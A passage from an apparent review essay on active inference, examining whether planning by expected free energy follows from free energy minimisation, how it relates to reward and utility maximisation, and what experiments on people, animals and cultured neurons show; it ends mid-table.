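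Kenny needs two approximations to get from here to the standard G. One treats the agent's beliefs after an observation as equal to its beliefs before it. If they were actually equal, the information gain would be zero. The derivation avoids this only by applying the approximation to one term and not to another.

Kenny proposes that agents minimise the divergence KL[q(s|π)||p(s)] alone, dropping the entropy term. One formula then covers both perception and action, because the divergence becomes ordinary variational free energy once all the observations have been made. He shows that the divergence can never be smaller than a preference term minus the information gain. Lowering it can therefore be expected to raise the information gain, but he notes that it may not, because the relation is an inequality and the preference term can also change. On this account, agents tend to be curious, but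 they still need a preference distribution before they can plan.

### How supporters now state the claim

Friston's recent work openly describes the role of G as that of a prior. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues write that planning emerges from placing priors over an agent's possible paths so that they minimise expected free energy. The paper's co-authors include Tschantz and Buckley, who co-wrote the 2020 objection.

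In the equations of Friston and colleagues, the agent's model gives each path a probability before the agent acts. This prior probability depends on habit and on exp(−G), where G is the path's expected free energy. Minimising variational free energy then makes the agent's belief about its path match that prior. The minimisation would work equally well with a different score in the prior, so it cannot explain why the score is G. For the form of G, Friston and colleagues cite a 2023 derivation that applies the free energy principle to whole paths through time.

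They also argue that curiosity cannot be trained into an agent as a fixed response. The information an agent stands to gain depends on what it already believes, so the same view of a room may be informative today but not tomorrow. A rule that maps observations directly to actions would become outdated as the agent learned. This is a good reason for an agent that seeks information to recalculate its expected gain each time, but it does not show that an agent must seek information in the first place.

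### Putting curiosity into the model

Another group has tried to close the gap by deriving G from variational free energy after all. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, published a theorem in April 2025 that does this by enlarging the generative model. Besides the usual preferences, they multiply the model by three "epistemic priors":

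- one that favours plans which leave many future states open
- one that favours states whose observations are predictable
- one that favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the parameters of its model

Minimising the ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model is then the same as minimising the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term that penalises changes in belief.

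The theorem works because free energy contains the negative logarithm of the model. Multiplying the model by exp(X) therefore subtracts X from the free energy, and an agent that minimises free energy will then seek X. Each epistemic prior is the exponential of a quantity required for the derivation, but the same method would work for any other quantity. For example, a prior proportional to the exponential of the number of chocolates eaten would make the agent pursue chocolate, even though a taste for chocolate does not follow from the free energy principle.

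de Vries and colleagues had no simulations to report and called their results conceptual. A new paper with the same title followed in June 2026. In it, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, state that they did not choose the epistemic priors to express intuitive preferences, but constructed them so that G would appear. The priors are also unusual in that they depend on the agent's posterior beliefs, which in turn depend on the priors. The program has to search for beliefs that are consistent with the priors they generate, and in the tests it reliably found them.

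The new paper's main contribution to the dispute is a set of experiments that switch the epistemic priors on and off. In a T-maze, a reward lies in the left or right arm, and a cue in a side passage shows which. In the Reactivity Maze, a cue shows which of several places is the right goal, but reading it drops the agent at a random location, and the agent can instead settle for a small safe payoff. In DoorKey, a standard test for reinforcement learning, the agent sees only the nine squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents succeeded in these shares of episodes:

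| What the agent minimises | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| The same, corrected for optimism about chance | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Free energy with preferences and epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard G, over fixed sequences of actions | 100% | 61% | not tested |

The agents in the first two rows never visited the cue in either maze, in 200 episodes each. They had preferences and minimised free energy, but they guessed which arm to enter. The agent with the epistemic priors visited the cue every time. These results support the 2020 objection, even though Nuijten and colleagues ran the tests to support the theory.

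The correction in the second row addresses a separate fault. An agent that takes its goal as given may also infer that chance events will go its way. Removing this optimism alone raised the success rate in DoorKey from 4 to 89 per cent, and the epistemic priors made no further difference there. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that the agent comes across the key and the door while moving around, so it does not need to search for them.

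The last row shows a weakness in the five planning steps above. A fixed sequence of actions cannot represent a plan such as "read the cue, then do whatever suits the state I reach". Every sequence that begins with the cue looks likely to fail, so the agent undervalues the cue and visits it in only 66 per cent of episodes. The agent with epistemic priors avoided this problem because it worked out what to do in each state it might reach.

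### Curiosity as a requirement

The most recent contribution, Kouw's *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (August 2026), removes the information term from the agent's model. Kouw starts from the Bethe free energy, a version of free energy that a program can calculate piece by piece across a network of variables. He first proves that, if the agent's model of the world stays fixed while it plans, this quantity reduces to the preference cost plus a term that keeps the agent close to its habitual policies. The result has no information term, which agrees with what Millidge and colleagues found using a different method.

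Kouw then adds a requirement that the agent's plans must be expected to yield at least a certain amount of information. He sets the minimum equal to the entropy of the preference distribution. The agent now scores its policies by

preference cost − γ × information gain

where the weight γ is whatever value satisfies the requirement. If the agent's plans are already informative enough, γ is zero and its curiosity switches off. If γ is 1, the score is exactly G.

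In the food example, the animal visits the tree only if γ is above about 0.95. Kouw's requirement gives a γ of about 0.77, so an animal that takes its most probable option would go to the berries. G is therefore one setting on a scale, and the Bethe free energy gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

Kouw tested the method on a grid with the cue at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps away from two possible goals. Over 200 trials, the agent with the requirement visited the cue every time and reached the correct goal in 84 per cent of trials. The agent that minimised standard G never visited the cue and reached the correct goal in 45 per cent. Its preferences assigned a probability of 0.998 to the reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to nothing happening yet, so each step of delay counted as badly as a loss. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was much worse than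 a delay, the same agent visited the cue on every trial and failed only once. Minimising G therefore does not guarantee that an agent will seek information, even when that information would decide the outcome.

The 84 per cent figure also needs qualifying. Kouw presents γ as solved for rather than tuned, but no plan on this grid could supply the required information, so γ rose to 1,000, a ceiling he had chosen. In a separate test that required less information, γ settled at intermediate values.

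In another of his tasks, curiosity reduced an agent's early success at finding a reward. In each trial, the agent could either read a cue that showed where the reward was or try a gate whose destination it did not know. It tried the gate in each of the first 29 trials and had to guess where the reward was, getting 34 per cent right. Once it had learned where the gate led, it read the cue instead and was right every time. An agent that knew where the gate led from the start read the cue from the first trial and was always right.

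Kouw disagrees with the epistemic priors used by his Eindhoven colleagues, with whom he wrote the April 2025 paper. He thinks a demand for information describes what one wants from planning and does not belong in an agent's prior knowledge of the world.

### Whether planning follows from error minimisation

On present evidence, planning by expected free energy does not follow from minimising prediction error alone. It also needs a preference distribution and something that brings information gain into the score. Friston uses a prior over policies for this, Nuijten a set of epistemic priors and Kouw a constraint. Their results show that planning by expected free energy can be written as a form of free energy minimisation, which is useful for building agents, but not that a system which minimises free energy has to plan this way. The 2023 derivation that Friston and colleagues cite may offer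 a stronger argument that it must, but the work on discrete planning models since 2020 suggests otherwise.

In reply to the dark room problem, Seth and colleagues argued that an agent would leave the room because expected free energy favours information. If the information term is an added assumption, this reply is weaker, since it amounts to saying that agents leave dark rooms because they are curious.

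An agent can have a reason to explore without such a term if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the animal in the food example keeps choosing between the tree and the berries each day, and the tree stays as it is. Trying the tree today lowers its chance of a meal by 30 percentage points. But it has an even chance of finding fruit, and if it does, it can eat every day instead of on 80 per cent of days. The visit therefore raises its chance of a meal on each later day by an average of 10 percentage points. If more than three days remain after today, the expected gain in food is greater than the loss. Millidge and colleagues likewise expect that a principled account of exploration will have to link time steps and model what the agent learns between them.

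The animal that plans ahead loses interest in the tree as its remaining days run out, whereas under G the tree's bonus is the same on the last day as on the first. A researcher who uses G to model an animal therefore assumes that the animal values information for its own sake, at a fixed rate equivalent to γ = 1.

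## How this relates to maximising reward or utility

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise reward, and in economics an agent maximises utility, a number that measures how much it values an outcome. An active inference agent has a probability distribution over outcomes instead. A short formula converts rewards into such a distribution, and some versions of active inference are equivalent to maximising reward or utility, written in different notation. In other versions, agents also favour uncertainty or information, so they behave differently.

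### Turning rewards into probabilities

If an outcome o brings a reward r(o), the corresponding preference is

p(o) = exp(βr(o)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(βr) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β sets how sharply the distribution favours the better outcomes. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) interpret β as how motivated the agent is to reach the states with the most reward.

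Now suppose the agent minimises the divergence between the outcomes it predicts, q(o), and this preference. Substituting the formula for p(o) gives

KL[q(o)||p(o)] = ln Z − βE[r] − H[q(o)]

The agent cannot change Z, so it lowers the divergence by raising β times its expected reward plus the entropy of its outcomes.

In the simplest case, outcome A has a reward of 1 and outcome B has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the preferences are 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. A reward maximiser always takes A, but a divergence minimiser that can choose any mixture takes A 73 per cent of the time, because its outcomes then match its preferences and the divergence is zero. Always taking A would leave a divergence of 0.31. The two agents become more alike as β grows. The divergence minimiser takes A 88 per cent of the time when β is 2, and more than 99 per cent when β is 5.

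The difference also depends on the agent being able to randomise between A and B. If it must choose one outright, neither option has any entropy and A has the lower divergence, so minimising divergence means choosing A. But an agent that draws its choice with probability proportional to exp(−G), as many active inference agents do, again takes A 73 per cent of the time.

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the behaviour of a reward maximiser. For a divergence minimiser, it has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the share of A rises from 73 per cent to almost 100. The preference distribution therefore specifies how much the rewards matter compared with entropy, which a ranking of outcomes does not.

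The conversion can fail when reward has no upper limit. If every extra apple is worth one more unit of reward, the values of exp(βr) add up to infinity, so no set of probabilities can be proportional to them.

### Paying for a coin toss

The entropy term can make a divergence minimiser accept a lower average reward. Suppose one option always yields a reward of 0.6, and the other yields 1 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble's average reward is 0.1 lower, but its outcome has an entropy of 0.69. With β = 1 the agent gambles, and it switches to the safe option only when β exceeds about 6.9.

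An agent like this does not maximise expected utility under any utility function over these outcomes. Suppose it values tea and coffee equally. Choosing between them by coin toss adds 0.69 to its score, so with β = 1 it would give up as much as 0.69 units of reward for the toss. Once the coin had landed, it would give up reward again for another toss. An expected utility maximiser that values the drinks equally would give up nothing for the toss, because it values the toss the same as either drink.

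Wolfgang Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out a well-known argument against such preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone who does not maximise expected utility violates certain axioms of preference. According to the argument, people who violate these axioms will make a series of choices sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. A defender of divergence minimisation could reply that the agent is getting the variety it prefers, but would then be conceding that the agent's objective is not expected utility.

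Removing the entropy term makes the equivalence exact. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state under a particular encoding. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to describe a state that has probability p under its model, so more probable states have shorter descriptions. In the smallest case, A takes 0.45 bits to describe and B takes 1.89. An agent that minimises average description length always chooses A, as a reward maximiser does.

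Average description length is average surprise measured in bits. An agent that minimises its average surprise under a fixed model therefore maximises expected utility, where the utility of an observation o is ln p(o). Berseth and colleagues' Tetris agents were rewarded this way, but their model kept changing with what they saw, so their utilities changed too.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) distinguish two kinds of goal, evidence objectives and divergence objectives. An evidence objective maximises the average log preference for the predicted outcomes, while a divergence objective minimises the difference between the distribution of predicted outcomes and the whole preference distribution. In a simulation, they used a preference distribution with two peaks, at 1 and 4. The evidence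 objective put nearly all the predicted outcomes in a single spike at the preference distribution's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks.

Millidge and colleagues argue that divergence objectives could explain probability matching, because minimising a divergence produces precisely that behaviour. In laboratory tests where one option pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time, although they would earn more by never choosing it.

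Divergence minimisation produces probability matching only for a particular preference. If one option gives the reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, someone who picks the better option nine times in ten gets the reward 82 per cent of the time. A divergence minimiser would make the same choices if its preference for getting the reward were 0.82, which corresponds to a β of about 1.5. With a preference of 0.73 it would choose the better option 79 per cent of the time, and with a preference of 0.9 or more it would always choose it. Divergence minimisation is therefore compatible with probability matching, but does not predict it unless β is fixed independently.

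They also trace curiosity to the entropy term, because the entropy of an agent's observations includes the information those observations carry about hidden states. But the rest of that entropy is ambiguity, which comes from noise. An agent that seeks entropy would therefore value an instrument that produces random readings as much as one whose readings vary equally but reveal something. Expected free energy avoids this because its ambiguity term cancels the part of the entropy that comes from noise.

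### Control as inference

The idea of treating the choice of actions as a problem of inference is older than active inference. In the founding paper on the filter that bears his name, Rudolf Kalman noticed that controlling a system and estimating its hidden state involve matching equations. His result applied to linear systems with quadratic costs and bell-curve noise. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, extended it with a relationship much like the reward formula:

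probability of the future measurements from a state ∝ exp(−future cost from that state)

The future cost is what a controller expects to incur if it acts as well as possible from then on. Using this relationship, a program written to estimate a hidden state can also find the best way to act.

The duality requires a cost function that adds a penalty for undesirable states to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the system moves under control and how it would move by itself. Suppose a drifting boat would pass an island on either side with equal probability, and the penalty is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Forcing the boat to the left would have a total cost of 0.69. Steering so that it passes on the left with a probability of 0.73 gives the lowest total expected cost, 0.38. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies the same scheme to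 planning in the brain, with a default policy that the planner reweights by the exponential of each state's value.

Todorov concludes that only some control problems have a counterpart in estimation, while Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, hold that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy. Despite appearances, the two results are compatible, because they concern different tasks. Specifying an optimal policy through prior beliefs means giving the agent the belief that it will move between states in the way that minimises cost, which it then fulfils. Someone still has to work out which movements minimise cost, and that is the control problem itself. Friston and colleagues accept that active inference does not solve this problem explicitly, though they also show how an agent can infer a policy from a prior belief about where it will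 end up.

In machine learning, the best-known method of this kind is control as inference. It adds a yes-or-no variable to the agent's model for whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward, so rewards must be zero or less. The agent assumes the answer is "yes" and infers which action it took. For actions with rewards of 0 and −1, the probabilities of "yes" are 1 and 0.37. If both actions are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives the better one a probability of (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 0.73.

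Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compared the two frameworks term by term in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* and found that they differ mainly in where the goal enters the model. Control as inference adds the goal as an extra variable to an otherwise accurate model of the world, whereas active inference biases the agent's prior over observations towards what the agent wants. When they moved this bias from the prior to the likelihood, they obtained exactly the objective that control as inference uses in fully observed worlds.

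Where the goal is placed affects exploration. With no prior bias among actions, control as inference favours random actions, while active inference favours informative observations. Suppose two doors offer the same expected reward, and one has a map behind it. An agent using control as inference chooses between them at random, but an active inference agent chooses the door with the map.

The objectives differ in what they add to β times the expected reward:

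| Objective | Added term |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, or average surprise under a fixed model | None |
| Divergence from preferred outcomes | Entropy of the outcomes |
| Expected free energy | Information the outcomes carry about hidden states |
| Control as inference | Entropy of the agent's actions |

Engineers have also connected the frameworks. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control in partially observed worlds. According to the survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), one simple active inference controller becomes, in a limiting case, a PI controller, a standard industrial device that responds to present and accumulated error.

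### When active inference agents maximise reward

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when an active inference agent maximises reward. They used a strict standard, Bellman optimality, under which no other policy has a higher expected reward from any state at any time. They assumed that the agent knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, and that it infers hidden states exactly.

There is a proof that, as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of any fixed sequence. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, the agent takes one that keeps its future states varied and its observations informative. Curiosity for its own sake, which distinguishes active inference from reward maximisation, only breaks ties in this limit.

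Even then, the standard way of choosing actions is Bellman optimal only for agents that plan a single step ahead. It compares fixed sequences of actions, which cannot depend on what the agent sees along the way. The agents that undervalued the cue in the Reactivity Maze had the same weakness.

A recursive method called sophisticated inference corrects this. It starts from the last decision, works out the best action in every state the agent might reach, and then uses the results to evaluate the decision before it. Da Costa and colleagues show that, with β at its limit, this method is backward induction and is therefore Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. In practice, programs for sophisticated inference usually infer hidden states only approximately, so the optimality guarantee does not fully apply to them.

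### Descriptions that fit any behaviour

The translation also works in the other direction, so active inference can be accused of being trivial. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) propose that perception and action both reduce the divergence between a system's actual distribution and a target distribution. The target represents both the agent's model of the world and its preferences, and choosing a target proportional to exp(r) recovers ordinary reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that divergence minimisation can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern, "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target".

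If a moth circles a lamp until it burns, we can say its target distribution made burning at the lamp very likely. If it flies away instead, we can say its target was the darkness outside. The divergence is zero in both cases, so we can't use this description to predict what the moth will do until we fix the target. Wentworth's definition has the same problem. Any state has a short description under some encoding, so the definition tells us nothing until we specify a particular one.

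The same charge applies to utility functions. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the moth did and 0 to everything else, the moth has maximised its utility. Friston and colleagues made this complaint in 2012, writing that "value" in such theories is only a name for whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They claimed that active inference avoids this circularity because higher levels of the brain, and ultimately natural selection, shape an agent's prior beliefs. But natural selection could also shape a reward function, so this reply gives active inference no advantage.

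Both theories rule out some behaviour when a researcher fixes part of the description in advance. For example, if the outcomes are defined as only tea and coffee, expected utility theory rules out paying for a coin toss to choose between them. A defender could make the theory fit this behaviour by counting "tea chosen by a coin" as a separate outcome, but after enough such changes it would again fit any behaviour.

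Active inference can make similarly testable predictions. Suppose a person chooses tea over juice 73 per cent of the time, and juice over water 73 per cent of the time. If they choose with probabilities proportional to fixed preferences, they should choose tea over water 88 per cent of the time. This prediction could easily fail, but a reward-based model with the same random choice rule also makes it, so confirming it would not favour active inference. To tell the theories apart, an experiment has to vary how much the person can learn from each option while holding the rewards constant.

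### Criticisms of the free energy principle

Other objections concern the mathematics of the free energy principle, the claim that any persisting system can be described as minimising free energy. Recent versions of the principle apply to systems with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside, as a membrane does for a cell. Given the state of the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside. Friston argues that the inside of such a system will behave as if it were inferring what is outside the blanket.

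Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that different papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways, and found counterexamples to a central lemma in the original argument. Where the lemma does hold, the system's "belief" must equal the true probability of the outside states given the blanket, and they concluded that this does not justify describing the system as performing inference. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that the critique addressed an early formulation, and discussed which couplings between a system's parts the argument must exclude.

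Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle's assumptions on simple linear systems. The assumptions held only for a narrow range of parameters and required a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. The argument for the principle also equates the change in a system's average state with the average of the changes, which is not generally true even in these systems. Their criticism carries extra weight because several of them have built active inference agents. In a reply, Heins and Da Costa derived the conditions under which sparse connections between variables do and do not produce a Markov blanket. Some of these objections may not apply to newer versions of the principle, which describe whole paths through time and do not assume that the system has reached a steady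 state.

In statistics, a Markov blanket is a tool for simplifying calculations in a model. Researchers working on the free energy principle often treat it as a real boundary between an organism and its environment, but Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the mathematics alone cannot support this. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply that the principle is a way of modelling systems that look as if they model their surroundings, so using it does not involve mistaking the model for the system. Their defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the principle reveals what organisms really do.

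These criticisms weaken the step from "this system persists" to "this system minimises free energy and has preferences". Anyone who attributes goals to a system because it persists needs separate evidence of what it predicts and how it acts on its prediction errors. The criticisms don't affect active inference as a method of building models. The hill-climbing car and the agents in the T-maze ran on equations that researchers wrote, so they would have behaved the same way whether or not the free energy principle is true of all persisting systems.

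### What the reward description leaves out

The most distinctive feature of active inference is that it can express goals and beliefs in the same format. In most current models, a designer specifies the preference distribution separately, and Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accepts that it then works much like a reward function. He adds that the separation isn't essential. In one formulation, an agent's preferences are what it predicts when it averages over everything it might do. Someone who expects to swim on nine mornings out of ten would have a preference of 0.9 for swimming, and a change of habit would change the preference without any new reward. In a reward-based account, learning what usually happens and learning what is valuable are different processes.

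Active inference also measures information and preferences in the same unit, because expected free energy counts both in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A programmer who adds a curiosity bonus to a reward has to decide how much reward a given amount of information is worth. Active inference does not remove this decision, because when rewards are translated into preferences, one unit of reward is worth β nats, and the programmer has to choose β.

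Active inference can also describe systems that were not trained with a reward. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), which applies the theory to control, notes that the theory needs no explicit reward function, although the designer still supplies a distribution of preferred observations. A system trained only to predict has no such distribution, but it assigns probabilities to its inputs, and inverting the reward formula converts these into values. For example, a weather model that gives sunshine a probability of 0.9 and rain 0.1 would give sunshine a value 2.2 nats higher than rain. The model would act on these values only if its outputs could affect the weather and some process used those outputs to reduce its prediction errors. An ordinary forecasting service assigns the same probabilities but does nothing to bring about the sunshine it predicts.

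## Evidence from people, animals and cultured neurons

Experiments on living systems provide stronger evidence that brains predict their inputs than that perception and action share an objective. To support the shared objective, an experiment needs a result that rival accounts of action don't also predict. The main rival is reward learning, in which animals repeat actions that have brought reward.

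### Brains that predict their inputs

In 2012 Georg Keller and two colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of mice running through a virtual tunnel. The scenery normally moved in step with the mouse's running. When the researchers briefly froze it while the mouse kept running, some neurons responded strongly. They responded much less when the scenery froze during a replay that the mouse's running didn't control. The neurons were therefore sensitive to a mismatch between how the scenery moved and how it should have moved given the mouse's running. A reward-learning account doesn't predict this result but is compatible with it, since an animal seeking reward would also benefit from anticipating what it will see.

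Rowan Hodson, Marishka Mehta and Ryan Smith reviewed the evidence in 2024 and found modest support for predictive coding, though models in which signals travel only inwards could also explain some of the positive results. Most studies of active inference had fitted models to people's choices to describe differences between individuals or groups. The models fitted reasonably well, but researchers had not focused on formally comparing them with rivals such as reinforcement learning.

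### Predictions or commands

If the motor cortex sends predictions to the spinal cord, its outgoing connections should resemble those from higher visual areas to lower ones. Adams and colleagues argue that they do. Both sets start in the deep layers of the cortex, spread widely, and act on a type of receptor associated with modulating other signals. The similarity is suggestive, but a system that sends commands instead of predictions could be wired the same way.

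Edward Evarts's recordings from monkeys in the 1960s fit the idea of motor commands more naturally than the idea of predictions. The monkeys moved a handle while a weight either helped or resisted them. The firing of many motor cortex neurons that send signals towards the spinal cord depended more on the force required than on the position of the wrist. Defenders of active inference can reply that sensors in the tendons register force, so the brain can predict force as well as position. In that case, recordings from these neurons alone could hardly show whether the force they signal is predicted or commanded.

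In the late 1970s Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi cut the sensory nerves from monkeys' arms. The monkeys could still point to a target without seeing the arm. Their spinal cords could not compare sensed muscle length with a predicted length, so the descending signal had to drive the muscles without that comparison, much as a command would. Reward learning is compatible with both predictions and commands, because it concerns which movement an animal selects, not how the nervous system carries it out.

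### The rubber hand illusion

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in 1998. A participant looks at a rubber hand while their own lies hidden behind a screen, and an experimenter strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people come to feel the touch on the rubber hand, as though it were their own. When they then close their eyes and point to their hidden hand, they point too close to the rubber one.

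The rubber hand illusion shows that people can remove a mismatch between their senses by changing a belief, even one as basic as where their hand is. Vision locates the touch on the rubber hand, proprioception locates the real hand elsewhere, and the brain estimates a position between the two. This doesn't support active inference's claim about action, since any theory in which the brain weighs its senses by their reliability predicts the same result. A reward-learning account doesn't explain the illusion by itself, but could add such a theory of perception.

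In 2021 Pablo Lanillos and colleagues ran a later version of the experiment that bears on action. They used virtual reality to show people a hand to one side of their real one, and measured the forces their real arm produced. People pushed slightly towards the virtual hand, whichever side it was on, and produced little or no force when the two hands overlapped. The researchers had predicted this from a free-energy model in which the belief about the hand's position shifts towards the virtual hand, and the arm then moves to fit the belief.

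Nobody rewarded the participants for pushing, so a simple reward-learning account doesn't predict the result. A controller that tries to keep the hand where it started doesn't explain it either, because if it wrongly estimated that the hand had drifted towards the virtual one, it would push the other way. However, a controller that adopted the seen position as its new target would push in the observed direction. The experiment is still among the better evidence for the theory, because the model's specific and slightly odd prediction turned out to be right.

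### Do people expect what they want?

Kulveit predicts that if the brain stores goals as expectations, people should do some wishful thinking by default. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes preferences as an "optimism bias" in an agent's model.

To test for a desirability bias, psychologists have long asked people to guess whether the next card from a deck will be marked. A marked card brings a gain in some rounds and a loss in others, and people predict one more often when they want it. But in 2010 Paul Windschitl and colleagues argued from five experiments that people are often realistic about the odds, and that desire mainly affects their guesses when they have little basis for choosing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single distribution, which should bias the estimated odds as well as the guess. A reward-based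 account can explain it, since a hopeful guess has almost no downside.

In 2019, Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues reported evidence closer to Kulveit's example of mistaking a stranger's face for a friend's. They showed people blends of a face and a scene and asked which was stronger. Participants earned money for correct answers, and a separate bonus gave them a reason to hope for one of the two. Although accuracy paid best, their answers leaned towards what they hoped to see. Activity also rose in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to the hoped-for category, so the bias was partly in perception as well as in the answers.

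These results suggest that desires influence perception without determining what people believe about the odds. This fits better with a brain that keeps wants and expectations partly separate than with one that stores them in the same distribution. Reward learning can also explain the perceptual bias if valuable things attract more attention. The experiments did not test the role of precision, so they cannot distinguish active inference from other explanations.

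### Choosing between snack lotteries

Unlike an expected utility maximiser, an agent that minimises the divergence between its predicted and preferred outcomes favours variety, as in the coin toss between tea and coffee. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested this difference on 20 university students who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours.

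The students rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries of one to four equally likely snacks. At the end, the researchers played out one of the student's choices for real. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

Students generally preferred better snacks, and 16 of the 20 also leaned towards lotteries with a greater variety of snacks. The effect of variety was statistically significant in 14 of those 16, but three students significantly preferred less variety. The divergence model fitted 15 students better than a model based on expected utility alone. One student accounts for about two-thirds of its total advantage, but the divergence model also did better when Schwartenbeck and colleagues used a comparison method less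 sensitive to outliers.

They also looked at trials where the divergence model clearly favoured one lottery and the utility model did not. Students chose that lottery 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked out these trials using models they had already fitted to the same students' choices.

In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw only a square in one of the colours. They too preferred sets with more colours. This makes it less likely that the preference for variety depends on food, but people may just like seeing more items on a screen.

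A model that only maximises expected utility does not predict these results. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model with a novelty bonus could fit them, but object that such a bonus is *ad hoc*, whereas minimising surprise requires people to value entropy. The divergence formula they used does require this, but minimising average surprise under a fixed model does not, because it amounts to maximising expected utility.

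The word "surprise" can therefore lead to opposite predictions. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward-learning model in which a surprising outcome is worth less to a person, so that frequent surprises lead to more cautious choices. Someone who avoids uncertain options seems to be minimising surprise in the everyday sense, but Schwartenbeck and colleagues use "minimising surprise" to describe someone who picks the most varied lottery. An experiment can test surprise minimisation only if the researchers specify the formula for surprise in advance.

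In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, people made several decisions at once and had to work out which decision had led to which outcome. The study compared a surprise-minimising model with four alternatives, three of which were the same model with its inference mechanism switched off. All five models had a learning rate and a parameter for how consistently people choose, as reward-learning models do. The comparison can show that people need some way of assigning outcomes to decisions, but it doesn't test surprise minimisation against reward learning.

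The same difficulty affects evidence from exploration. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, a simulated rat chose between a small certain reward and a larger one of unknown probability. When the larger reward came half the time, the rat sampled the risky option for about ten trials and then switched to the safe one, but when it came three-quarters of the time, the rat kept choosing the risky option. Reinforcement learning programs that add a bonus for uncertain options also explore early and settle later, so seeing this pattern in a real rat would not distinguish active inference from reinforcement learning.

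### A model of the frontal cortex

Rodents can learn the structure of a task and reuse it when the reward locations change. In experiments by El-Gaby and colleagues, animals visited four rewarded places on a grid of nine wells in a repeating cycle, A, B, C, D. The cycle stayed the same when the places changed between blocks of trials. Many cells in the medial frontal cortex tracked how far the animal had progressed towards its next goal, whichever goal that was.

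Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, built a two-level active inference agent to explain these findings. The upper level learns the cycle, and the lower level finds the way through the maze. A separate mapping links each abstract goal to a location, and the agent relearns only this mapping when the locations change. After learning the cycle in one block, the agent performed almost optimally in 39 new blocks. An agent without this mapping, trained in advance on all 40 blocks, failed to master three of them.

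One quantity in the model measures how close the agent is to its goal. It rises as the agent approaches each goal and drops after the reward, much as successive groups of cells become active as an animal progresses towards a goal. The match is qualitative. Van de Maele and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated cells in their simple version track distance to the goal, not progress as such.

A reward-learning agent that discounts distant rewards would show a similar rise, because the value of its location grows as it nears the reward. The paper mainly compares its agent with other active inference agents and with one that picks its goals at random. These comparisons show that separating a task's structure from its locations helps, but a reward-learning agent could also separate them.

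### Cultured neurons that play Pong

The best-known experiment on the theory used a single layer of brain cells in a dish. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) grew mouse or human cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to signal where the ball was. Which electrode was active signalled the ball's position along the paddle's line of movement, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, signalled its distance. Firing in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

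After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received unpredictable pulses for four seconds, and the ball then set off in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the cultures should learn to hit the ball.

The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies later on? |
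|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes, t = 6.15 |
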